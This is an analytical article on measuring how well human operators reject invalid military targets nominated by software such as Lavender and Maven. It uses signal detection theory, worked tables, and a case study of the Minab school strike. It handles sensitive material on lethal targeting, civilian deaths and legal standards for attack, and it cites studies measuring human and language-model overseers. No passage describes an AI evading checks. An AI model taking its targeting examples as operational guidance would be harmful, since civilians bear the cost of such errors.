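# Estimating how well operators catch invalid targets when combat records lack ground truth

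## Sensitivity, bias and the missing column in combat records

Some armed forces now use software that searches surveillance and intelligence data and proposes people, buildings or vehicles to attack. Such a proposal is called a nomination, whether it comes from a machine or a human analyst. Douer and Meyer (2018) noted in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* that governments respond to public worry about these systems by assuring people that a human stays in the loop. In the simplest arrangement, an operator looks at each nomination and approves or rejects it. This protects people only if the operator can recognise an invalid target, meaning a nomination that fails the stated standard for attack, and then rejects it.

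The approval rate, the share of nominations that operators approve, cannot show how well they catch invalid targets. An operator who approves 95 of every 100 nominations may be weeding out a good machine's few bad proposals, or may be agreeing with almost anything that appears on the screen. This question underlies the dispute over Lavender, a system the Israeli military reportedly used to mark suspected militants in Gaza.

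Statisticians and psychologists developed signal detection theory in the 1950s to handle questions of this kind. It applies wherever somebody must sort cases into two types on imperfect evidence. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists lie detection, jury verdicts, medical diagnosis and factory inspection among its uses. The theory mainly serves to separate how well a person tells the two types apart from how ready that person is to give one answer rather than the other. The calculation requires knowing which type each case belonged to, and combat records seldom contain that information.

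### From nomination to assessment

Armed forces organise targeting differently and publish little about their files, but the main steps are much the same. A machine or an analyst nominates a target, and the file then typically contains an identity or a location, a time, the sources behind the nomination and, if software produced it, perhaps a numerical score. The operator's review adds a decision, its time and the post of the person who made it, and may include reasons. An approved nomination can still lapse if the target moves or no aircraft is free. If a strike goes ahead, the record gains a weapon, a place and a time. Post-strike assessment then checks what the weapon hit and whom it harmed, and may be anything from a few minutes of drone video to a long inquiry.

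Nearly all these entries describe the force's own actions. Whether the target was valid depends on facts about the person or building that were already true before anyone opened the file, and no step in the sequence automatically reveals them. Video that shows a house collapsing will rarely show whether the man inside had the role recorded in the file.

Rejected nominations leave even less evidence. Without a strike there is no assessment, so the records don't distinguish valid targets that operators wrongly rejected from invalid ones they rightly rejected. Records of strikes can also be circular. If staff list a dead man as a combatant because an operator approved him as one, his recorded status only repeats the approval.

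### The four outcomes

A reviewed nomination is either valid or invalid, and the operator either approves or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. The table below gives the count of each for a hypothetical reviewer, Operator A, who handles 1,000 nominations, 100 of them invalid.

| | Invalid targets | Valid targets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator rejects | 40 (caught) | 10 (wrongly rejected) | 50 |
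| Operator approves | 60 (missed) | 890 (rightly approved) | 950 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A combat record would normally contain only the right-hand column, with 950 approvals and 50 rejections. Filling in the two middle columns requires knowing whether each nomination was valid. Without that, nobody can know the invalid share (the share of all nominations reaching the operator that are invalid, 10% here) or how the 50 rejections split between valid and invalid nominations. A reviewer who rejected 50 nominations at random would leave the same totals.

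Two proportions, calculated from the middle columns, describe how the operator decides. The catch rate is the share of invalid nominations that the operator rejects, 40 out of 100, or 40%. The wrongful-rejection rate is the share of valid nominations that the operator rejects, 10 out of 900, or 1.1%. Each is a share of its own column, so neither changes merely because the machine sends a different proportion of bad nominations. The operator's habits may change with that proportion, though. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) reviewed research on airport baggage screening in which people who rarely met prohibited items reported fewer of them and also raised fewer false alarms. An operator who hardly ever sees an invalid target might likewise become more inclined to approve.

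### Sensitivity and the criterion

Signal detection theory assumes that each nomination gives the operator an impression of how wrong it looks. Invalid targets look more wrong on average, but impressions vary, so a valid nomination will sometimes look worse than an invalid one. The impressions from valid and invalid nominations can be plotted as two overlapping bell curves. The operator sets a threshold and rejects any nomination that looks more wrong than that.

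Two numbers then describe the operator. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in units of their standard deviation. The criterion, c, is the distance of the threshold from the neutral point where the curves cross. With the invalid target as the signal and rejection as the "yes" answer, the formulas are:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(wrongful-rejection rate)

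c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(wrongful-rejection rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve with that proportion of the area under the curve to its left, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.16) is about −1. For Operator A, z(0.40) is −0.25 and z(0.011) is −2.29, which gives a d′ of 2.03 and a c of 1.27.

A d′ of zero means that an operator does no better than chance. Operator A's d′ of 2.0 means that A can tell valid nominations from invalid ones fairly well. A positive c means a lean towards approval, and A's c of 1.27 is a strong lean, so A needs a great deal of evidence that something is wrong before rejecting a nomination. If A's sensitivity stayed the same and the threshold moved to the neutral point, the model predicts that A would catch about 85 of the 100 invalid targets instead of 40, but would also reject about 139 valid nominations instead of 10. Whether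 a commander should accept that exchange is a moral and military judgement.

Separating sensitivity from bias matters because they need different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov describe factory inspectors who find fewer faulty items as their shift wears on. Usually the inspectors have become less willing to report faults, not worse at seeing them, so measures that address failing perception would not help. Likewise, better intelligence or training might raise an operator's d′, while a bias towards approval calls for a change in instructions, incentives or workload.

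The sign of c can mean different things in different studies. Many researchers treat the genuine match or the correct machine output as the signal, and acceptance as "yes". Swapping the two roles leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so a positive value in those papers means a lean towards rejection.

### The equal-variance assumption

The formula for d′ measures sensitivity free of bias only if both curves are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov call the assumption of equal width "particularly suspect", and it cannot be tested with yes/no answers. A record of approvals and rejections, even with each target's validity filled in, yields only one catch rate and one wrongful-rejection rate. The equal-variance model has two unknowns, d′ and c, so it fits any such pair perfectly. Letting the widths differ adds a third unknown, and two rates are not enough to estimate all three.

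Testing the assumption requires several pairs from the same operator. Researchers get them by asking for graded answers, such as ratings on a seven-point scale from certainly valid to certainly invalid, and treating each step on the scale as a possible threshold. They can also instruct operators to be stricter in one session than in another.

Sterchi and colleagues tested d′ with professional airport screeners, and it failed. In one experiment, 31 screeners examined X-ray images of bags, first under normal instructions and then after being told to flag bags more readily. Their d′ fell when they flagged more, although their ability to see a weapon had not changed. In another, the researchers found from the confidence ratings of 124 officers that the curve for harmless bags was about half as wide as the curve for bags with prohibited items, likely because some prohibited items are much harder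 to spot than others. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* describes the same pattern in perception experiments, where trials with a target often vary more than trials without one.

Invalid targets probably vary in the same way, since a stale address may be easy to notice and a mistaken identity very hard. For cases where nobody has collected graded answers, Sterchi and colleagues recommend reporting a second measure, d_a, next to d′:

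d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(catch rate) − s × z(wrongful-rejection rate)]

The ratio s is the width of the curve for ordinary cases divided by the width of the curve for the signal, and the value suggested for baggage screening is 0.5. With that value, Operator A's estimated sensitivity is about 1.1, little more than half the d′ of 2.0. The two models also predict different catch rates if A became stricter. At a wrongful-rejection rate of 15.5%, curves of equal width imply a catch rate of 85%, and curves with an s of 0.5 imply 65%. There is no particular reason to expect the baggage-screening value to hold for targeting, but the gap is large enough to treat any single d′ from a reviewer who leans strongly towards approval as provisional. In the airport data, d′ overstated sensitivity.

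### Rates of 0 and 1

A smaller problem is that d′ is undefined when an operator catches every invalid target or wrongly rejects no valid one, because the z of 0 or 1 is infinite. The usual fix adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses (hits + 0.5) / (N + 1) for the hit rate and adjusts the false-alarm rate the same way.

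The correction barely changes Operator A's d′, which moves from 2.03 to 2.02. It matters a good deal for the reviewer whom critics have most in mind, who approves all 1,000 nominations. This reviewer's catch rate and wrongful-rejection rate are both 0. The correction changes them to 0.5/101 and 0.5/901, giving a d′ of 0.68 even though the reviewer has not distinguished invalid targets from valid ones. The positive value comes entirely from the unequal sizes of the two groups, 100 invalid and 900 valid. Anyone who publishes a corrected d′ should therefore print the raw counts beside it.

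Pooling many reviewers' answers before calculating also avoids infinite values. But the result then describes only the group, so a few careful reviewers can hide a careless majority, or the reverse.

### Three senses of rubber-stamping

People who say that an officer rubber-stamps a machine's output may mean that the officer catches few invalid targets, cannot tell them from valid ones, or does not examine the evidence. These claims often occur together, but any of them can be true without the others, so each needs its own proof.

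The claim that an operator catches few invalid targets is about results, and the catch rate measures those results directly. Operator A lets 60 of 100 invalid targets through, which many people would call rubber-stamping, and A's respectable d′ does not help the people hit by those 60 strikes.

An operator who cannot tell invalid targets from valid ones has a d′ near zero, however many targets they reject. This may not be the operator's fault. Douer and Meyer point to cases in which a person must decide solely on input from automated functions and cannot evaluate it independently. An officer in that position could read every file closely and still do no better than chance, because nothing in the files distinguishes bad nominations from good ones.

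Neither d′ nor the catch rate measures whether an officer examined the evidence. An officer who never opens a file and simply rejects whatever the machine has scored low may have a d′ well above zero if the scores are informative, even though all the discrimination is the machine's. Laboratory researchers can sometimes isolate the person's own contribution by asking for a judgement before the machine gives its advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses this design where the data allow. It counts only cases where the person's first decision differed from the AI's recommendation, and measures how often the person then accepted good advice and how often bad. This comparison is impossible with an approval log that records no first decision, because an officer who agreed after independent thought and one who deferred leave the same entry.

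### Signal detection theory as a measure of oversight

Researchers began judging human supervisors of AI in these terms fairly recently. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that oversight is effective only if people reliably detect the system's errors, and that sensitivity and response bias are the right tools for studying this. The European Union's data-protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warned that adding a human to a decision process does not by itself ensure better outcomes. Douer and Meyer had already reached a similar view of autonomous weapons using a mathematical model, in which the human's share in causing the outcome is often low even when the human performs major functions.

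In the experiments in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people in Britain judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, some received a recommendation from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence with the AI's help but got no recommendation. Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups, but the criterion, c, did. People who saw a recommendation accepted a theme on less evidence than people who worked alone, with c shifting by 0.19 to 0.34 depending on the design. Those who explored without a recommendation stayed close to the unaided group. Participants who knew more about this kind of puzzle had a higher d′ but were no less prone to the shift.

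If the finding carries over to targeting, showing operators the machine's verdict could bias them towards approval in a way that an accuracy test would miss, and experience would offer little protection. The evidence is still thin, because each person judged only ten puzzles in training and ten in the test. That is too few to estimate individual sensitivity precisely, and a difference that was not statistically significant may still exist.

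The criterion can also move towards rejection. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) asked five language models, acting as overseers, to accept or reject recommendations, some of which contained a planted error. The study kept the recommendation and the content of the evidence fixed, but varied how detailed an account of the worker model's checking came with the answer and whether each piece of evidence carried a label naming the option it described. Without the labels, as the account went from absent to very detailed, the wrongful-rejection rate rose from 39% to 60%, accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, and c went from −0.94 to −1.58. The catch rate stayed above 99% throughout. The overseers had become more suspicious, but an evaluator who saw only the accuracy figures would have concluded that they had become less competent. Labels reduced wrongful rejections in every overseer,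 but in three of the five the rate still rose with the detail of the account.

These overseers were software, and they always had in front of them the review that exposed each error. Few officers with an intelligence file have that advantage. Because the catch rates were so close to 100%, the reported d′ values of 2.4 to 2.7 also depend on the correction for extreme rates.

Face recognition is the nearest parallel to the everyday task of checking a machine's proposals. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of photographs, including false matches from four commercial algorithms. The researchers grouped the false matches by the strictest setting each would have passed. The reviewers' catch rate fell from about 91% in the most lenient group to 79% in the strictest, and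 their d′ fell from 1.81 to 1.24. They also rejected a third of the true matches, so their general tendency was the opposite of Operator A's. The design probably encouraged this, because nine of the twelve pairs each person saw were false and nobody told them what the algorithm had decided.

d′ declines because a stricter algorithm makes fewer mistakes, and those that remain look more like valid targets. Sensitivity therefore depends on both the operator and the particular stream of nominations, so a figure from last year's version of a targeting system may be too high for this year's better one. Even when algorithms were similarly accurate, the volunteers were noticeably worse at catching some algorithms' errors than others'.

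Edakoth and colleagues could score every answer because two photographs either show the same person or do not. Langer and colleagues point out that some errors cannot be checked this way. Someone must choose a standard of fairness before measuring how well people detect unfair outputs. Targets present the same difficulty. A man who is a valid target under one rule for membership of an armed group may be an invalid one under another, so the operator's catch rate will change with the rule even if every decision stays the same.

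## Deciding what counts as an invalid target

Operator A's figures show how much the choice of rule can matter. Suppose a machine has linked all 1,000 nominated men to an armed group. If an evaluator counts any man with a genuine link as a valid target, 100 of the nominations are invalid and A catches 40 of them. But suppose another 100 of the men have genuine links only as clerks, police officers or former fighters, and A rejected five of them. An evaluator who requires current membership of the armed wing will count those 100 as invalid too, and A's catch rate will fall from 40% to 22.5%.

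| Rule for a valid target | Invalid nominations | Caught | Catch rate | Wrongful-rejection rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any genuine link to the group | 100 | 40 | 40% | 1.1% (10 of 900) | 2.03 |
| Current member of the armed wing | 200 | 45 | 22.5% | 0.6% (5 of 800) | 1.74 |

A rejected the same 50 men in both rows. An evaluator who chooses the rule after seeing the decisions can therefore largely determine the score.

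### Membership and affiliation

In a written response to the Guardian's questions about Lavender, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) defined a lawful target as a person "identified as a member of an organized armed group", such as Hamas's military wing, or a person who directly participates in hostilities. The IDF also said that this rule did not change during the war, that internal directives impose further restrictions, and that analysts must independently check each target against the definitions.

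The rule is hard to apply in Gaza because Hamas has run a government there as well as a military wing, so "Hamas operative" can mean a fighter or somebody on the public payroll. In an April 2024 report on Lavender by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, a source complained that the people who trained the system had used the term loosely and included civil defence workers. Another asked whether it covered a man who helped Hamas without drawing a salary, or one who had since left. The IDF denied using any artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of operatives eligible for attack.

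Under the IDF's stated rule, a job in the police or civil defence does not make someone a valid target, though an individual officer may also belong to the military wing. Former members do not count as members, so the evaluator needs evidence of whether and when a person left. An unpaid helper becomes a target only if the help amounts to direct participation in hostilities, and lawyers disagree about where that begins. They also disagree about who counts as a member. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2009 guidance limits membership to people whose continuous function is to take a direct part in hostilities, which would exclude a brigade's full-time cook. Some governments, including that of the United States, define membership more broadly. The IDF's statement does not settle whether the cook is a member, so an evaluator who adopted it would still have to decide.

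A machine's category of valid targets can differ greatly from the legal one. In *Expedient or Reckless?*, war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott imagines a model that looks for males of fighting age with a connection to somebody in Hamas's political, military or administrative apparatus. He argues that its output would give little indication of whether a person was targetable, and that killing on that basis alone would be criminal. The example is hypothetical because the real settings are not public. If an evaluator used such a category as the standard, an operator who correctly rejected a tax clerk would be marked as having wrongly rejected a valid target.

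Elliott also relays a claim from the press's intelligence sources that the military loosened Lavender's search parameters in the first weeks of the war. The IDF could still be right that its legal rule on whom it may attack stayed the same, because the parameters determine only whom Lavender nominates. The standard for an invalid target should follow the legal rule, since otherwise loosening the search would cause invalid nominations to be counted as valid.

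### What was true and what looked true

The word "identified" in the IDF's statement is also a problem, because read literally it could make a lawful target of a man whom analysts sincerely but wrongly took for a fighter. Attackers do have to act on what they can know. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (Amnesty International, 2026) summarises the duty under international humanitarian law as doing everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, including gathering up-to-date intelligence. A commander who does all that and is still wrong may have broken no rule, even though he killed a civilian.

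An evaluator can define validity by the facts or by what a reasonable reviewer would have believed. The factual definition suits questions about results, such as how many invalid targets get past review, while the reasonable-belief definition suits questions about an officer's conduct. In its statement, the IDF takes the second approach to proportionality, the weighing of expected civilian harm against military advantage. It says commanders assess proportionality on the information available beforehand, not in hindsight. The statement does not explicitly apply this approach to whether a person was a fighter.

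It is better to define validity by the facts than by reasonable belief. If the test is whether the file supported approval, a force that collects less intelligence will have fewer contradictions in its files and so will count fewer invalid targets. Whether the operator could have discovered the error should be recorded separately. The facts also have to come from outside the force's own strike records, which can be circular.

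### Person, place and moment

Nominating a person as a target usually depends on several claims: that he has been correctly identified, that he belongs to the armed wing, that he lives in a particular flat and that he is there now. Any one of these can be false while the others are true. If he left the flat an hour before the strike, the strike can kill the people still there, yet an evaluator who checked only his membership would score the approval as correct.

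The simplest solution is to record a verdict on each claim and call the nomination invalid if any claim the operator had to review was false at the moment of decision. If the man left home after the approval, the operator did not miss anything. The strike crew or the commander may have, since the duty, as Amnesty International summarises it, includes cancelling an attack when it becomes apparent during its execution that the target is not a military objective. Any such failure should be counted in a measure of their performance, not the operator's.

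Expected civilian harm needs its own entry. In a comment on Elliott's article, Cox, a former military lawyer, stressed that selecting a target and estimating the incidental harm are separate steps. Elliott accepted this but disputed much of Cox's other criticism. An operator may be right to reject a genuine fighter as a target because the attack would kill too many bystanders. Unless the evaluator records the reason, that rejection will look like a mistake.

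### Errors the operator could and could not have seen

An error is detectable if something in the file the operator saw distinguishes the nomination from a valid one. For example, the photograph may show a different man from the one in the intercepted video, or the address may contradict a later report. An undetectable error leaves a file that looks the same as a valid one. If an informant has lied consistently about a neighbour, even the most careful operator will approve the neighbour as often as a real fighter. On such nominations an operator's d′ is zero, and the expected catch rate equals the wrongful-rejection rate.

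Some errors fall between these: the file does not reveal them, but a further check would. The operator could perhaps have opened another database, requested a new satellite image or telephoned the analyst. Whether the error counts as the operator's depends on whether they had the access, authority and time to do so, and the evaluator has to settle this beforehand. Procedure also matters, because officers who check only whether the target is male, as sources reportedly described for Lavender, will approve the wrong man even when the file contains enough to show the mistake.

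The evaluator must also judge detectability independently of the operator's decision. If an error counts as undetectable because nobody detected it, every operator will have a perfect detection rate. Hindsight makes errors look easier to detect than they were, because people who know that a building was a school will find clues in a file that looked ordinary before the strike.

### The school in Minab

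On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Iranian authorities put the death toll at 168, which Amnesty International could not independently corroborate.

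The school building was once inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the Iranian force that the United States meant to attack. Satellite images examined by Amnesty International show the building within the compound's perimeter in October 2013, but by October 2016 new walls and three gated entrances separated it from the compound. Images from 2017 and 2018 show painted grounds and walls like those of other schools in the area. The Reuters report *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* found that archived copies of the school's website placed it next to the compound. Some pupils were the children of Guard personnel, but that does not make a school a military objective, so the nomination was invalid on the facts.

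The United States has not published an explanation of how the target passed review. In March, people briefed on preliminary findings gave the first account, telling CNN that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had created the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Military Times reported at the time that members of Congress were asking whether a human had verified the target.

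Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry later gave the Los Angeles Times a fuller account anonymously. The site was still classified as a Guard facility when it entered Maven, Palantir's software for planning attacks, which combines more than 150 data inputs. One analyst had noticed the changes as early as 2019, but had logged them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated information, though it is not clear why. Palantir said that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

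These details leave it unclear whether the person who approved the strike could have detected the error. Commercial satellite images or the 2019 note could have exposed it, but no public source describes what the approver had on the screen. If the file held a recent image showing a football pitch and painted walls, the approver missed a detectable error. If it held only the old classification and an old image, nothing in it contradicted the nomination, though a careful reader might still have noticed from the date that the evidence was stale. Rejecting the target on that ground would have been right here, but rejecting every old file would also stop valid targets, so such a rule works more like a stricter criterion than like better sensitivity.

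"The approver" was also several people. According to the Los Angeles Times, the review traditionally passes through analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. An imagery specialist could have found what a launch crew had no way to see. The Pentagon's specialists in preventing civilian harm might have helped, but Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it looked at the site. The officials were unsure that such a review would have been enough.

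The most detailed public findings since March come from the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran, which reported in September that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. It found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), an article on the advocacy site Antiwar.com, opens by describing the attack as intentional, but the passages it quotes make the narrower claim that the United States was reckless in choosing the building, and they give outdated intelligence as the most likely explanation. These findings concern a state's precautions and would not by themselves justify recording a miss against one officer whose file was wrong.

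The Pentagon's findings remain secret. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an investigation under a general from outside Central Command and promised to share the truth, according to Fox News's *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). Accounts of its progress conflict. *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, summarizes a July CNN report that the military had for months failed to launch the last phase. In September, officials told the Los Angeles Times that the report had been nearly complete for several months. The two accounts may concern different inquiries, since The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* mentions both a delayed intelligence review and an independent investigation that began in March. By October, Hegseth's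 advisers planned to withhold the report until after the November elections, according to sources cited in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, but a Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing.

On the evidence so far, the Minab strike should count as a miss for the American review process as a whole. It should count against an individual approver only if the school would have shown up in the file or in a check the approver had the means and time to make.

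### Two catch rates from one set of decisions

Suppose an operator receives 100 invalid nominations, and 60 of them contain errors nobody could detect from the file. The operator rejects 30 of the other 40. The overall catch rate is 30%, but the catch rate for detectable errors is 75%.

That 75% assumes that all 30 rejections came from the detectable group. An operator who wrongly rejects 5% of valid nominations will probably also reject about 5% of the 60 undetectable ones, because their files look the same. That accounts for three of the 30 rejections, so the operator caught 27 of the 40 detectable nominations, or 67.5%. At the same 5% wrongful-rejection rate, d′ is 1.12 for all invalid nominations and 2.10 for the detectable ones. The first figure measures how well review protects people outside, and the second measures the operator's skill with the evidence supplied.

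Reporting only the share of detectable errors caught would be a mistake, because it could hide a drop in how many errors are detectable. Suppose the force stops putting satellite images in its files, and 20 of the 40 detectable errors become undetectable. If the operator now rejects 15 of the remaining 20, the share of detectable errors caught is still 75%, but the overall catch rate has halved to 15%, even though the operator has not become any worse.

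### A checklist for writing the standard down

- Name the legal rule or directive that decides validity, with separate wording for people and for buildings.
- State how the rule treats police officers, civil defence workers, former members, unpaid helpers and non-fighting members of the armed wing.
- Define validity by the facts, and choose in advance what to do with cases that the evidence cannot settle. Leaving them out, or calling them all valid, will change the catch rate.
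- List the claims under review (identity, membership, location, presence) and record a verdict on each.
- Fix the moment at which the claims must be true, normally the operator's decision.
- Record rejections for excessive civilian harm separately from rejections for mistaken status.
- Say which reviewer the score describes, and keep a copy of the file exactly as that person saw it, including the dates of images and reports.
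- Specify which outside checks the reviewer had the access, authority and time to make.
- Have people who don't know the outcome judge whether each error was detectable, and publish both catch rates with the raw counts.
- Date the standard before scoring begins. If it changes, rescore the earlier decisions under the new version before comparing them with later ones.

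## What an approval rate can and cannot show

The approval rate is usually the easiest figure to obtain once an evaluator has written down a standard. It can't show alone how many invalid targets an operator catches, but the evaluator can use simple arithmetic to work out what else they would need to know.

### One equation with three unknowns

Every rejection falls on either an invalid nomination or a valid one. The invalid nominations that an operator rejects, as a share of all nominations, equal the invalid share multiplied by the catch rate. The valid ones equal the remaining share multiplied by the wrongful-rejection rate. Adding the two gives an identity:

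rejection rate = invalid share × catch rate + (1 − invalid share) × wrongful-rejection rate

The approval rate is 1 minus the rejection rate. Operator A rejected 40 of 100 invalid nominations and 10 of 900 valid ones, so the rejection rate is 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.011, or 5%, and the approval rate is 95%.

The identity holds for any reviewer and doesn't depend on bell curves or any other model of how people decide. But a combat record supplies only the left-hand side, the rejection rate, and the right-hand side has three unknowns. A longer record would make the rejection rate more precise but leave those three quantities undetermined.

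Suppose Operator B reviews the same 1,000 nominations as A and also rejects 50, of which 5 are invalid and 45 valid. B's catch rate and wrongful-rejection rate are both 5%, so d′ is zero. All four reviewers in this table have the same approval rate.

| Reviewer | Invalid share | Catch rate | Wrongful-rejection rate | Invalid targets approved per 1,000 nominations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer, good machine | 5% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
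| Operator A | 10% | 40% | 1.1% | 60 |
| Operator B | 10% | 5% | 5% | 95 |
| Weak reviewer, poor machine | 30% | 10% | 2.9% | 270 |

All four approve 95% of what they see. Researchers at Facebook ran into the same limit when they studied how strictly the company's human labellers applied its rules. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto et al., 2021) used signal detection theory to infer the labellers' thresholds, and noted that the method needs a source of ground truth.

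### If the evaluator knows the invalid share

Knowing the invalid share removes one unknown. That still leaves two, but it sets a ceiling on the catch rate. An operator can't have rejected more invalid nominations than the total number rejected, so:

catch rate ≤ rejection rate ÷ invalid share

If an operator approves 99% of nominations and 10% of nominations are invalid, every 1,000 nominations include 100 invalid targets but only 10 rejections. The operator therefore catches at most 10% of the invalid targets, even if every rejection is correct. If "rubber-stamping" means catching few invalid targets, the approval rate and the share of invalid nominations are enough to prove it in this case, without examining individual decisions.

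We can't conclude from the same numbers that the operator is unable to tell invalid targets from valid ones. If 9 of the 10 rejected nominations were invalid, the catch rate is 9%, the wrongful-rejection rate is 0.1% and d′ is about 1.7, not far below Operator A's. If only one was invalid, both rates are 1% and d′ is zero. Becoming stricter would probably let the operator catch many more invalid targets in the first case, but in the second it would only mean rejecting more nominations at random.

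To use the ceiling, the evaluator needs only a minimum for the invalid share. If at least 10% of nominations are invalid, the operator with 99% approval can't have caught more than 10% of the invalid ones. The minimum must come from a reliable source, such as a sampled audit, and must use the same standard for validity that the evaluator is asking about. When the evaluator tightens the membership rule and A's invalid share rises from 10% to 20%, the ceiling falls from 50% to 25%. A machine's accuracy in its developer's tests may have been measured under yet another rule.

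The ceiling on the catch rate quickly becomes useless as the machine improves. At a 99% approval rate, the ceiling is 50% if 2% of nominations are invalid and 100% if 1% are. A very high approval rate is therefore compatible with perfect review if the machine makes few enough mistakes.

A low approval rate does even less to show that an operator catches invalid targets. If 10% of nominations are invalid, an operator who approves only 70% may have caught all the invalid targets or none of them. The approval rate alone guarantees that the operator caught some only if they rejected more nominations than there were valid ones. Here, that means rejecting over 90% of nominations.

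### Changes in the rate that have nothing to do with the operator

A competent operator's approval rate rises when the machine improves. Suppose Operator A's catch rate and wrongful-rejection rate stay fixed. A approves 87% of nominations when 30% are invalid, 95% when 10% are invalid and 98% when 2% are invalid. Someone who saw only this trend might think A was becoming careless. Operator B, who rejects 5% of both valid and invalid nominations, would approve 95% throughout.

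That difference suggests a way to estimate the missing rates. If the evaluator knows the invalid share in two periods, and the operator's two rates were the same in both, the identity gives two equations with two unknowns. A's rejection rate rises by 7.8 percentage points when the invalid share rises by 20, so A's catch rate must exceed the wrongful-rejection rate by 39 points, and either period's rejection rate then gives both. But the operator's rates probably won't stay the same. The studies of baggage screening and face recognition suggest that people tend to miss errors that are rare or subtle, so an improving machine could easily lower the catch rate while it lowers the invalid share.

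The approval rate also depends on the nomination threshold, the score above which software nominates a candidate. Press reports say the Israeli military changed Lavender's threshold during the war. Suppose a looser threshold adds 1,000 nominations to A's original 1,000, and 400 of the new ones are invalid. If A approves valid and invalid targets at the same rates as before, A's overall approval rate falls from 95% to 89%. A then looks stricter, even though the number of invalid targets A approves has risen from 60 to 300.

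Informal checks can instead raise the approval rate. Suppose A telephones the analyst about the 40 nominations that A has recognised as invalid, and the analyst withdraws them before anyone logs a decision. The log now holds 960 nominations and 950 approvals, an approval rate of 99%. All 60 invalid targets in the log were approved, so A's catch rate there is zero, although the review still caught 40 of the original 100.

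The ceiling on the catch rate is also wrong here. Ten rejections divided by 60 invalid nominations is 17%, which is a true limit for the logged cases but far below what A achieved. The rejection rate and the invalid share have to cover the same set of nominations, counted from the moment the operator first sees each one. A force that wants credit for informal checking would need to log withdrawals with their reasons, because otherwise it could also claim credit for nominations that analysts dropped when the target had moved.

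The mix of cases can also change the overall approval rate. Suppose an operator approves 99% of nominations of weapons stores that other staff have already verified, and 80% of nominations of newly identified people. If the two kinds arrive in equal numbers, the overall rate is 89.5%. If the operator then becomes slightly stricter with both, approving 98% and 78%, while the verified stores grow to nine-tenths of the cases, the overall rate rises to 96%. Two operators on different shifts can have different overall rates for the same reason, so comparing them fairly requires a separate rate for each kind of case.

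A real change in the operator can look like any of these. In Benk and Miller's word-puzzle experiment, people who received the AI's recommendation, with or without an explanation, accepted themes on less evidence in the test than they had in training. People who worked alone or explored the evidence without a recommendation showed no such drift. The experiment was short, and participants stopped receiving feedback when the test began, so it offers little evidence about how officers change over months. But if a targeting unit's approval rate rose from 95% to 97%, the rate alone couldn't show whether the operators had drifted in this way or the software had improved.

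### Agreement with an AI

Researchers studying AI advice often report how frequently people agree with it. If the machine can only propose attacks, the agreement rate is the approval rate. If it can recommend either of two answers, the same identity holds with different labels. The rate of disagreement equals the share of advice that is wrong times the rate at which people reject wrong advice, plus the share that is correct times the rate at which they reject correct advice.

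If people agree in 90% of cases with an AI that is right 70% of the time, they reject at most a third of its wrong recommendations. They might reject a third of the wrong ones and none of the correct ones, or 10% of each, which would mean they couldn't tell which were wrong. An experimenter who knows the right answers can separate these possibilities by checking how often people reject the wrong recommendations, but an organisation using the AI for real work usually doesn't know which recommendations were wrong.

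Benk and Miller point out that an overall agreement rate can also hide a change in how much evidence people require before saying yes. Someone who becomes readier to say yes will agree more often when the AI says yes and less often when it says no, and the two changes can cancel out. Reporting agreement separately for each kind of advice would reveal the shift, but not whether the person was good at spotting errors.

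### The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court

Congress set up the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978 to rule on government requests for wiretaps and searches aimed at foreign powers and their agents. Its eleven judges work in secret and usually hear only from the government. According to Clarke's *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp*, federal agencies made 33,900 requests between 1979 and 2012 and the judges denied 11, an approval rate of 99.97%. Critics in the press called the court a rubber stamp, and a law professor told a Senate committee that the government's success rate raised a serious question about whether the court was doing its job.

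The dispute over the court's 11 refusals is about how many bad requests reached the judges, and the critics would have to establish that number. If 1% of the requests, or 339, failed the legal test, the court refused at most 11 of them, about 3%. If only 11 requests failed it, the court may have refused every one.

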